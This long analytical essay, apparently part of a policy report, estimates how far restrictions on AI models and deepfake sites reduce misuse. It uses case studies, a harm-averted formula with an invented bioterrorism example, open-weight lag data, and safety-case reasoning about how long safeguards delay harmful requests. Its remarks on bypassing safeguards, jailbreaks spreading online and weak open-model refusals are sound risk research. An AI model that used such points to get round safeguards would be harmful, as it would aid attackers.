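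### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In February 2018, the discussion site Reddit banned a forum for sexual deepfakes that had more than 90,000 subscribers. The ban led to the creation of MrDeepfakes, which opened within about a week, became the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities, and lasted seven years. Many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

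The deepfake pornography site MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the vote and the closure as a single event because they came too close together to separate their effects.

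The study covered three sites that remained open: the anonymous forum 4chan and two others, called Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. For the sections of each site where people share or request sexual deepfakes, the researchers built a synthetic control from that site's other pornographic sections. They then ran placebo tests on those other sections. They ranked sections by how sharply each departed from its control, relative to how closely the two had matched beforehand, with the largest departure ranked first.

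| Section | Average change in posts per week | Rank in the placebo test | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases equal about half of an average week's posts in the Website A section, a third on the 4chan board and an eighth under Website B's "AI-generated" tag. The number of newly active contributors also rose, by 111 a week on Website A and 11 on Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it.

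The placebo tests support some of these increases better than others. With ten boards to compare, the lowest possible *P* value for 4chan is 0.1, since one board has to rank first. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark this result as significant because it is the lowest attainable, but it is weak evidence by the usual standard. Ranking first among 27 or 51 sections is more convincing. Even then, the test can show that something unusual happened to that section, but not what caused it.

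### Did the users of MrDeepfakes move?

The increase on Website A began too early for the closure of MrDeepfakes to have started it. Posts began to pull away from the control in mid-March, and the gap was plain by mid-April, still weeks before the closure. Users could hardly have anticipated the closure, which followed the loss of a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that they anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. Starting the analysis on that date gave an average gap of 763 posts a week, slightly more than the 737 found when starting from 28 April. The two analyses weight the comparison sections differently, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a jump in posting when MrDeepfakes closed.

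An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site returned three days before the House vote. Every board lost its traffic, so the synthetic control allows for the outage itself, but not for differences in how the boards recovered. A backlog of requests could explain a few busy weeks, but not an increase that lasted until September. A lasting gap between the requests board and the synthetic control could still appear if the outage permanently cut the other boards' visitors but not the requests board's.

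On Website B, the growth was in the tag for AI-generated pornography in general, which includes pictures of people who do not exist. The site had introduced the tag only recently, so part of the growth may be users learning to apply it. If fans of celebrity deepfakes had arrived from MrDeepfakes, the "Celebrities" and "Fakes" tags would probably have grown too. "Celebrities" shrank and "Fakes" followed its expected trend, although neither result is statistically significant. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that people may have started avoiding those labels.

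All three comparisons also fail to account for the improvement and spread of image generators throughout 2025, which would have increased AI-made pornography on any site regardless of laws or closures. Sections for other kinds of pornography cannot be used to estimate that trend. A section for AI-made images of invented people would be a better comparison, if a site had one.

The study also does not subtract what disappeared with MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research that counted 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors on the site, or about 130 posts a week over seven years. Subtracting 130 would leave most of the increase at Website A in place, so the omission doesn't overturn the finding that posting failed to fall. But it does undermine the explanation. Even if MrDeepfakes had been three times as busy by 2025, its lost posts would equal only about half of Website A's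 gain. And 111 extra contributors a week for 23 weeks makes more than 2,500, which is more people than the earlier research found posting on MrDeepfakes in its entire history. (Some may be counted twice, because anyone who had been silent for two months counts as new.)

The increase is therefore too large to consist only of MrDeepfakes' contributors moving to other sites, just as the rise in other suicides in Belgium was too large to come from people who could no longer use gas. Some of the newcomers may have been former MrDeepfakes viewers who began to post or make requests when it closed. That would be worse than displacement, but the study has no data on viewers. The closure may also have done some good that the study could not detect, if many casual viewers never looked for another site.

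Requests on 4chan appear to come from a different group of users. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. A site devoted mainly to celebrities would not have been a close substitute for people making these requests.

There is good evidence that neither the vote nor the closure visibly reduced activity on these three sites in the following five months. The evidence on whether activity moved to them is much weaker. Horta Ribeiro's earlier study of Parler could measure this kind of movement because it followed the same people from one network to another. Here, researchers might try matching the usernames of MrDeepfakes' contributors with those on Websites A and B, since some people keep a name when they move. This would not work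 for 4chan because its users are anonymous.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. In their first paper on the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Using a synthetic control, they also found more Google searches for tools that bypass internet blocks and more use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations.

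They later reached a different result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which analysed daily output from more than 36,000 users and measured its quality as well as its quantity. For a short time, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier finding of a 50% drop did not hold in general. The same method applied to the same event gave a different result with more people and another measure of output, which is a good reason not to rely on a single analysis of any of these cases.

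The finding about circumvention is more useful here, but it applies only partly to misuse. These people were doing lawful work, the order was directed at OpenAI, not them, and getting around a national block costs a few dollars a month at most. Their behaviour shows that *b*, the share who bypass a restriction, can start to rise within days when bypassing is cheap and carries little risk. The data don't measure the size of *b*, because people who search for a circumvention tool may not use one, and Tor users may want it for something else. They also don't show how many programmers switched to another AI tool. Bypassing would be harder if a company withdrew a model everywhere, because users couldn't get access by connecting through another country.

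### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted that October. The episode was close to ideal for measuring substitution because the dates were clear, the government chose them, and the withdrawal was temporary.

The return provides a second test. If misuse at a rival company rises on 12 June and falls again on 1 July, a general trend is an unlikely explanation. In an invented example, a rival's filters flag 200 requests a day before the withdrawal, 260 during it and 210 afterwards, while Anthropic's flag 300, 100 and 280. If the expected level is the average of before and after, the rival gained 55 requests a day and Anthropic lost 190, a crude offset of 29%. The true figure would be somewhat higher if some users stayed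 with the rival after 1 July.

No data of this kind seem to be public. The most useful record would have been a list of accounts that Anthropic had flagged for misuse in the weeks before 12 June, fixed before anyone knew how their users would respond. Anthropic could then have followed those accounts on its older models until the end of July. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such accounts, 450 make similar requests to the older models during the withdrawal, 200 turn up at other companies and 350 disappear. In July, 250 of the 350 resume on the restored models. A study that ended on 30 June would count all 350 as having quit, although most of their users had either waited or used tools that nobody was monitoring.

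Finding the 200 would have required help from rivals. The companies could have compared scrambled payment or device identifiers to learn how many accounts matched without seeing each other's customer lists. They would also have needed to run the same test requests through all their filters, because a rival with stricter filters would appear to receive more misuse even if nobody had moved. Services that host open-weight models could have reported their daily traffic, which would have covered some of the users who left commercial chatbots.

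Lawful customers would have made a useful comparison group. If 30% of ordinary programmers moved to a rival during the 19 days but only 10% of flagged accounts did, the misusers were either less committed or better at hiding, and closely reviewing a random sample could help show which. This analysis could have given a reasonable estimate for common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and malware, but it would reveal little about the rarest and most serious kinds, since 19 days is too short to expect even one case. If Anthropic and its rivals still have their logs from that summer, they could do much of this analysis now.

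## Combining the measurements into an estimate

Researchers could use company logs to see what happened to fraud or malware while a model was unavailable for 19 days, but biological attacks are too rare to measure a restriction's effect on them. For such rare harms, researchers have to combine separate estimates. They can take success rates from trials, switching rates from natural experiments and persistence from company records, and use expert judgement for the rest.

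The procedure starts with a list of the groups who might misuse the tool, separated by skill and commitment. For each group, researchers write down how many people would try (*N*), their chances of success with the tool (*pₐ*) and with the best substitute (*pₛ*), and the shares who would quit (*q*), switch (*s*) or bypass the restriction (*b*). Every input needs a best guess, a range and a source, even if the source is only somebody's opinion. The earlier formula then gives the harm averted in each group,

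*N*[(1 − *b*)*pₐ* − *s·pₛ*],

and the groups add up to the total. Finally, researchers move one input at a time across its range, leave the others at their best guesses, and see how far the total moves.

The number of groups to use depends on the harm. For biological attacks, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. Insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring, so their *b* is high. States gain less from AI relative to what they could already do, but a small improvement in their capability could matter more in absolute terms. Adding a group is worthwhile only if its inputs differ enough to change the total.

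### A worked example for a rare, severe harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 205 people in a country would try to use an AI model to carry out a mass-casualty attack in a given year. Of these, 200 are weakly committed novices and five are skilled and determined. The developer then restricts the model.

| | Novices | Skilled and determined |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | 200 | 5 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.01% | 1% |
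| Chance of success with the best substitute | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| Give up | 80% | 0% |
| Switch | 20% | 70% |
| Get around the restriction | 0% | 30% |
| Expected attacks a year without the restriction | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Expected attacks averted a year | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Share of the group's risk averted | 90% | 14% |

In total, the restriction averts 0.025 of the 0.070 attacks expected each year, or 36%. The expected average time between attacks in the country rises from 14 years to 22.

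Averaging the two groups would give a very different answer. Of the 205 people, 78% give up, 21% switch and fewer than 1% get around the restriction. Putting those shares and the average success rates into the formula gives 0.059 attacks averted, or 84% of the risk. This estimate is too high because nearly everyone who gives up is a novice, and most of the risk comes from five people who don't give up.

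### Which inputs matter most

If the substitute were half as good for the skilled group, with a success rate of 0.4% instead of 0.8%, the total averted would rise from 0.025 to 0.039, or 56% of the risk. The effect would be the same if half of those who switch gave up instead, because the formula multiplies *s* by *pₛ*, but determined people are by definition hard to deter. Halving any other input changes the total by at most 0.009, if *pₛ* stays at the same fraction of *pₐ* when *pₐ* changes. The quality of the substitute therefore matters most among the things a government or company might influence.

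Halving everything treats all the inputs as equally uncertain, which they are not. Here are some invented but plausible ranges:

| Input | Best guess | Range | Attacks averted a year | Share of risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of novices | 200 | 50 to 800 | 0.012 to 0.079 | 21% to 61% |
| Novices' success with the model | 0.01% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 0.012 to 0.061 | 22% to 55% |
| Novices' substitute, relative to the model | 50% | 10% to 100% | 0.027 to 0.023 | 38% to 33% |
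| Novices who give up | 80% | 50% to 95% | 0.022 to 0.027 | 31% to 38% |
| Number of skilled people | 5 | 1 to 25 | 0.019 to 0.053 | 65% to 20% |
| Skilled people's success with the model | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 0.019 to 0.053 | 65% to 20% |
| Skilled people's substitute, relative to the model | 80% | 40% to 100% | 0.039 to 0.018 | 56% to 26% |
| Skilled people who bypass | 30% | 10% to 60% | 0.027 to 0.022 | 39% to 31% |

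The substitute now matters less than the number of people who would try. A larger number of skilled attackers would increase the number of attacks averted but reduce the share of attacks averted, because the restriction does little to stop them. Someone deciding whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks needs the number, while someone asking whether it is enough needs the share.

Researchers can do little to narrow the range for *N*, since people planning an attack don't answer surveys, but they can narrow the range for *pₛ* with a large enough trial that includes an open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial by Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam. Ten novices wrote an attack plan with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. With so few people,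 the true share able to score above zero could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45% with Beam and from 2.5% to 56% with Kimi. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial this small, with no group working without AI, cannot establish that.

Changing one input at a time also doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. If there are 800 novices and each has a 0.03% chance, the restriction averts 0.223 attacks a year, about nine times the best guess. The usual remedy is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results. Some of the draws should be correlated. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed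 at, so *N* probably rises with *pₐ*. A simulation that ignores this link will underestimate the probability of the worst cases.

Some inputs also go out of date faster than others. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using a statistical relationship fitted to earlier trials. This method is more promising for hacking than for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites evidence that success in simulated cyberattacks rises predictably with a model's capability, whereas the effect on a complete biological attack is low and uncertain, and does not rise steadily from one generation of models to the next.

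### Harms that people can count

This kind of estimate is almost impossible to check. With 0.070 expected attacks a year, the chance of a decade without any is about 50%, and with the restriction in place it is 64%. A decade without attacks would therefore be only slightly more likely if the restriction worked as estimated than if it did nothing.

Sexual images made without consent are different because researchers can count them. Fontana and colleagues confirmed about 41 cases a day on X, even after the restrictions there. If a new safeguard cut that by 36%, the weekly count would fall from about 287 to 184. Chance would typically move the weekly count by about 17, or somewhat more because a few users make many of the requests, so a few weeks of data would reveal the change. Researchers could then correct *pₐ* and *b* from the observed counts, and would mainly need to find out how many people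 had moved to private tools.

For the rare harm, by contrast, the estimate is only as reliable as its inputs. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about the result can use it to identify which input they dispute. Two analysts might agree on everything except whether a determined group could do nearly as well with an open-weight model, and a trial could then settle much of their disagreement.

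### Borrowing from other fields

Rates from suicide prevention or criminology could fill the gaps, and the argument for using them is that the mechanisms are general. A small obstacle gives people time for a crisis to pass or a grudge to fade, whether the means is a pesticide or a website. Customers of the paid attack services that police seized in 2022 closely resemble the less committed misusers of AI, and visits to the revived sites were 80–90% lower than before. At least some people would very likely give up if an AI tool became harder to use.

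However, most of those studies involved substitutes that changed little over time, such as a second bridge, whereas the best open-weight models keep improving. OxyContin is a better warning because the illegal market that users moved to later developed deadlier products. An early study of an AI restriction could likewise find a low offset that has become high by the time people read the study.

Workarounds also spread more easily with chatbots than with physical barriers. Getting past a physical barrier does not make it easier for the next person, but someone who finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards can post it online. If 2% of misusers bypass a restriction at first and the share doubles every month, it reaches 64% after five months. A value of *b* from bridges or pesticides would not account for this spread.

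An error in the estimate also matters more when the harm is more severe. If 75% of people give up on making abusive images instead of the estimated 80%, a restriction leaves somewhat more images than expected. But if the same five percentage points are people able to cause an epidemic, they may account for most of the risk. Average rates are a poor guide to these few people, because the rates mostly describe the weakly committed, who are the majority in nearly every study.

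Borrowing a complete offset from another study is riskier than borrowing one input. In the worked example, attacks with the model fall by 0.055 a year and attacks with substitutes come to 0.030, an offset of 55%. Using the 16% offset from Sri Lanka's pesticide restrictions instead would give an estimate of 0.046 attacks averted a year, and using the 100% offset from OxyContin would give zero. Both offsets come from careful studies, but we can't tell from those studies which one applies.

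I would borrow *q* only for weakly committed people in the first few months, using a range of perhaps 50% to 95%. For determined people, it is safer to assume nobody gives up. The number who would try can only be borrowed to the nearest order of magnitude. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so Righetti had to draw on comparable events in other fields, and the resulting range for the share of people who would try spans a factor of 100 in every group. Even that range assumes a fairly steady rate, and Righetti notes that attacks may come in waves, as suicides can after news coverage. I would not borrow *pₛ* or *b*, because both depend on which AI tools exist now and researchers can measure them.

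### When a restriction only buys time

If the best substitute is an open-weight model, a restriction on a closed model may work only until open models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of that lag. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The shorter lag is the relevant one because a misuser can download either model.

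Even 93 days is slightly too long as an estimate of how long a restriction would have lasted. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the closed model reached that score, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Raschka finds that several earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

These figures are for general ability, and the lag in dangerous skills may differ. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months, using an index from the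 research group Epoch AI. The methods differ, so the apparent rise since mid-2026 may not be real.

Epoch AI also estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months in overall capability since January 2026. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) argues that this is probably too low because Epoch's test of whether an open model has caught up is generous and because companies hold back their most capable models. Only the first reason matters much here, because customers cannot misuse an unreleased model.

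Suppose that in the worked example, open models catch up after the lag and the substitute becomes exactly as good as the restricted model. The skilled group then loses nothing by switching. The effect on novices depends on whether they still find an open model too much trouble to use or can use one through a convenient website.

| Lag | Attacks averted in the first year if 80% of novices still give up | If everyone switches after the lag |
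|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Four months | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Seven months | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Open models never catch up | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If most novices still give up, the length of the lag hardly matters, because most of the benefit comes from inconvenience. If everyone switches, a seven-month lag provides three and a half times the benefit of a two-month one. Ignoring the lag would give an estimate of 0.025 attacks averted in every case, and the same figure in later years.

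An open model's own safeguards are unlikely to preserve much of the benefit. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, none of the open-weight models tested refused even half of the dangerous biology questions. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. Price is not much of an obstacle either, since AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it tested, and $85 with closed models of similar skill.

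Restricting one model and restricting every new model have different effects over time. If developers restrict each new model on release, misusers' tools stay a few months behind, and the benefit lasts as long as the policy does. Suppose the skilled group's chance of success with the newest model doubles every year. With a four-month lag, the substitute is 2^(−4/12), or 79%, as good as the newest model, close to the 80% in the worked example. With a seven-month lag, it is 67% as good, and the restriction averts 0.012 attacks a year in that group instead of 0.007. The gap between the newest model and the substitute would be larger just after a sudden advance. AISI saw such jumps in two closed models in April 2026 and does not know whether open models will repeat them as quickly.

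Delay can also prevent attacks after it ends, if defenders use the time. In the table, a four-month lag averts 0.008 attacks if everyone then switches. If defenders spend those four months making every attack 10% less likely to succeed, and the improvement lasts, they avert another 0.007 attacks every year. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for this reason. But preparing can also create new openings. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

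### Estimating how long people will persist

Few people have attempted a full estimate of this kind for AI. Clymer and colleagues, some of them at AISI, wrote an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. It works with time instead of the shares of people who quit and persist, using the formula given earlier. To find out how much the safeguards slow people down, testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests past them.

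A simplified version shows how persistence affects the result. Suppose that safeguards delay every AI-assisted attempt by *d* weeks, and that half of the people still trying give up every *h* weeks. Everyone reaches a given chance of success *d* weeks later, when only a share

(1/2)^(*d/h*)

are still trying. Their chances from then on are the same as they would have been without the delay, so the damage from assisted attempts falls to that share of its former level. With a ten-week delay, it falls to 25% for novices whose numbers halve every five weeks, but only to 93% for a determined group whose numbers halve every hundred. The same safeguard is strong or weak depending on who faces it, which is why Clymer and colleagues limit their case to novices.

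Their model also helps estimate how fast a developer must react. In one simulation, someone discovers a general way past the safeguards that everyone can use. Because attempts take months, the yearly risk takes about three months to pass the limit, so a developer that repairs the safeguards or withdraws the assistant within one month stays below it. The three-month figure depends on the simulation's inputs. The developer of an open-weight model cannot react in either way.

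Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious ones. I find it hardest to do that for the assumption that people who are refused keep using the same assistant, since many would switch to another. The developer could include open-weight models in the comparison case, but that would bring back the "boiling frog" problem.

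### Simulating cybercrime and bioterrorism

Murray and colleagues come closer to the group-by-group procedure in their models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They first use threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor when attackers have little or no help from AI. Experts, mostly simulated by language models, then estimate how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on two hacking tests. A Monte Carlo simulation combines these estimates.

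The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The models did not consistently show whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more, so an analyst should not assume that uplift always falls with skill. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The simulated experts closely matched the humans on probabilities but were less reliable on the quantities that mattered, often giving much lower figures for how much AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

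Righetti's model of bioterrorism divides lone attackers into three groups by scientific training. It multiplies six inputs, from the size of each group to the deaths if an epidemic takes hold. In one scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. The number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack.

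The ranges around those two figures are very wide, 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of this uncertainty comes from inputs that both figures share, such as the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and an error in a shared input moves both figures in the same direction. The ratio between them is therefore less uncertain than either figure, and the overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference. Eleven reviewers' median estimate rose by a similar factor, from 0.1% without the AI to 0.6% with it.

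Both models estimate how much AI adds to misuse, but not how much a restriction would remove. Estimating that would require values of *q*, *s* and *b* for each group. Adding these values would be simple in principle, and would show how much of the estimated increase any one developer could prevent.

### Expert forecasts with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked people to estimate the final risk directly. The study, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. They gave the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI. A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of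 safeguards*, reports the experts' medians:

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or 89%. The scenario behind this large reduction combines better refusals with requirements that frontier models be closed and that suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. Closing the models removes the best substitute, much as Germany's rule on steering locks removed the option of stealing an older car. Screening restricts access to a material that people need whichever model they use. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence of what one company's safeguards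 can achieve while open-weight models are a few months behind.

Forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate how much that progress helps in the laboratory. Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In a separate survey by Parry and colleagues, the median participant expected AI to help novices in the Active Site laboratory trial far more than it did.

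Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' questions again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without. Assuming that fivefold uplift, the median forecast rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

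One reason may be that the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and better-equipped novices would have little effect on leaks from professional laboratories. If novices accounted for a third of the original risk and the risk from them rose fivefold, the total would rise by a factor of 2/3 + 5/3, or 2.3, which matches the forecasters' prediction. The forecasters did not give such a breakdown, so this is only one possible explanation. Asking them for a separate forecast for each group would show whether it is correct.

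The median of the original forecasts was 0.3%, but the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was narrower in the second survey. By then, participants had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and people may move towards the group without learning anything about the risk. The organisers of a future survey could show half of the participants only the trial's results, to find out how much of the agreement comes from evidence.
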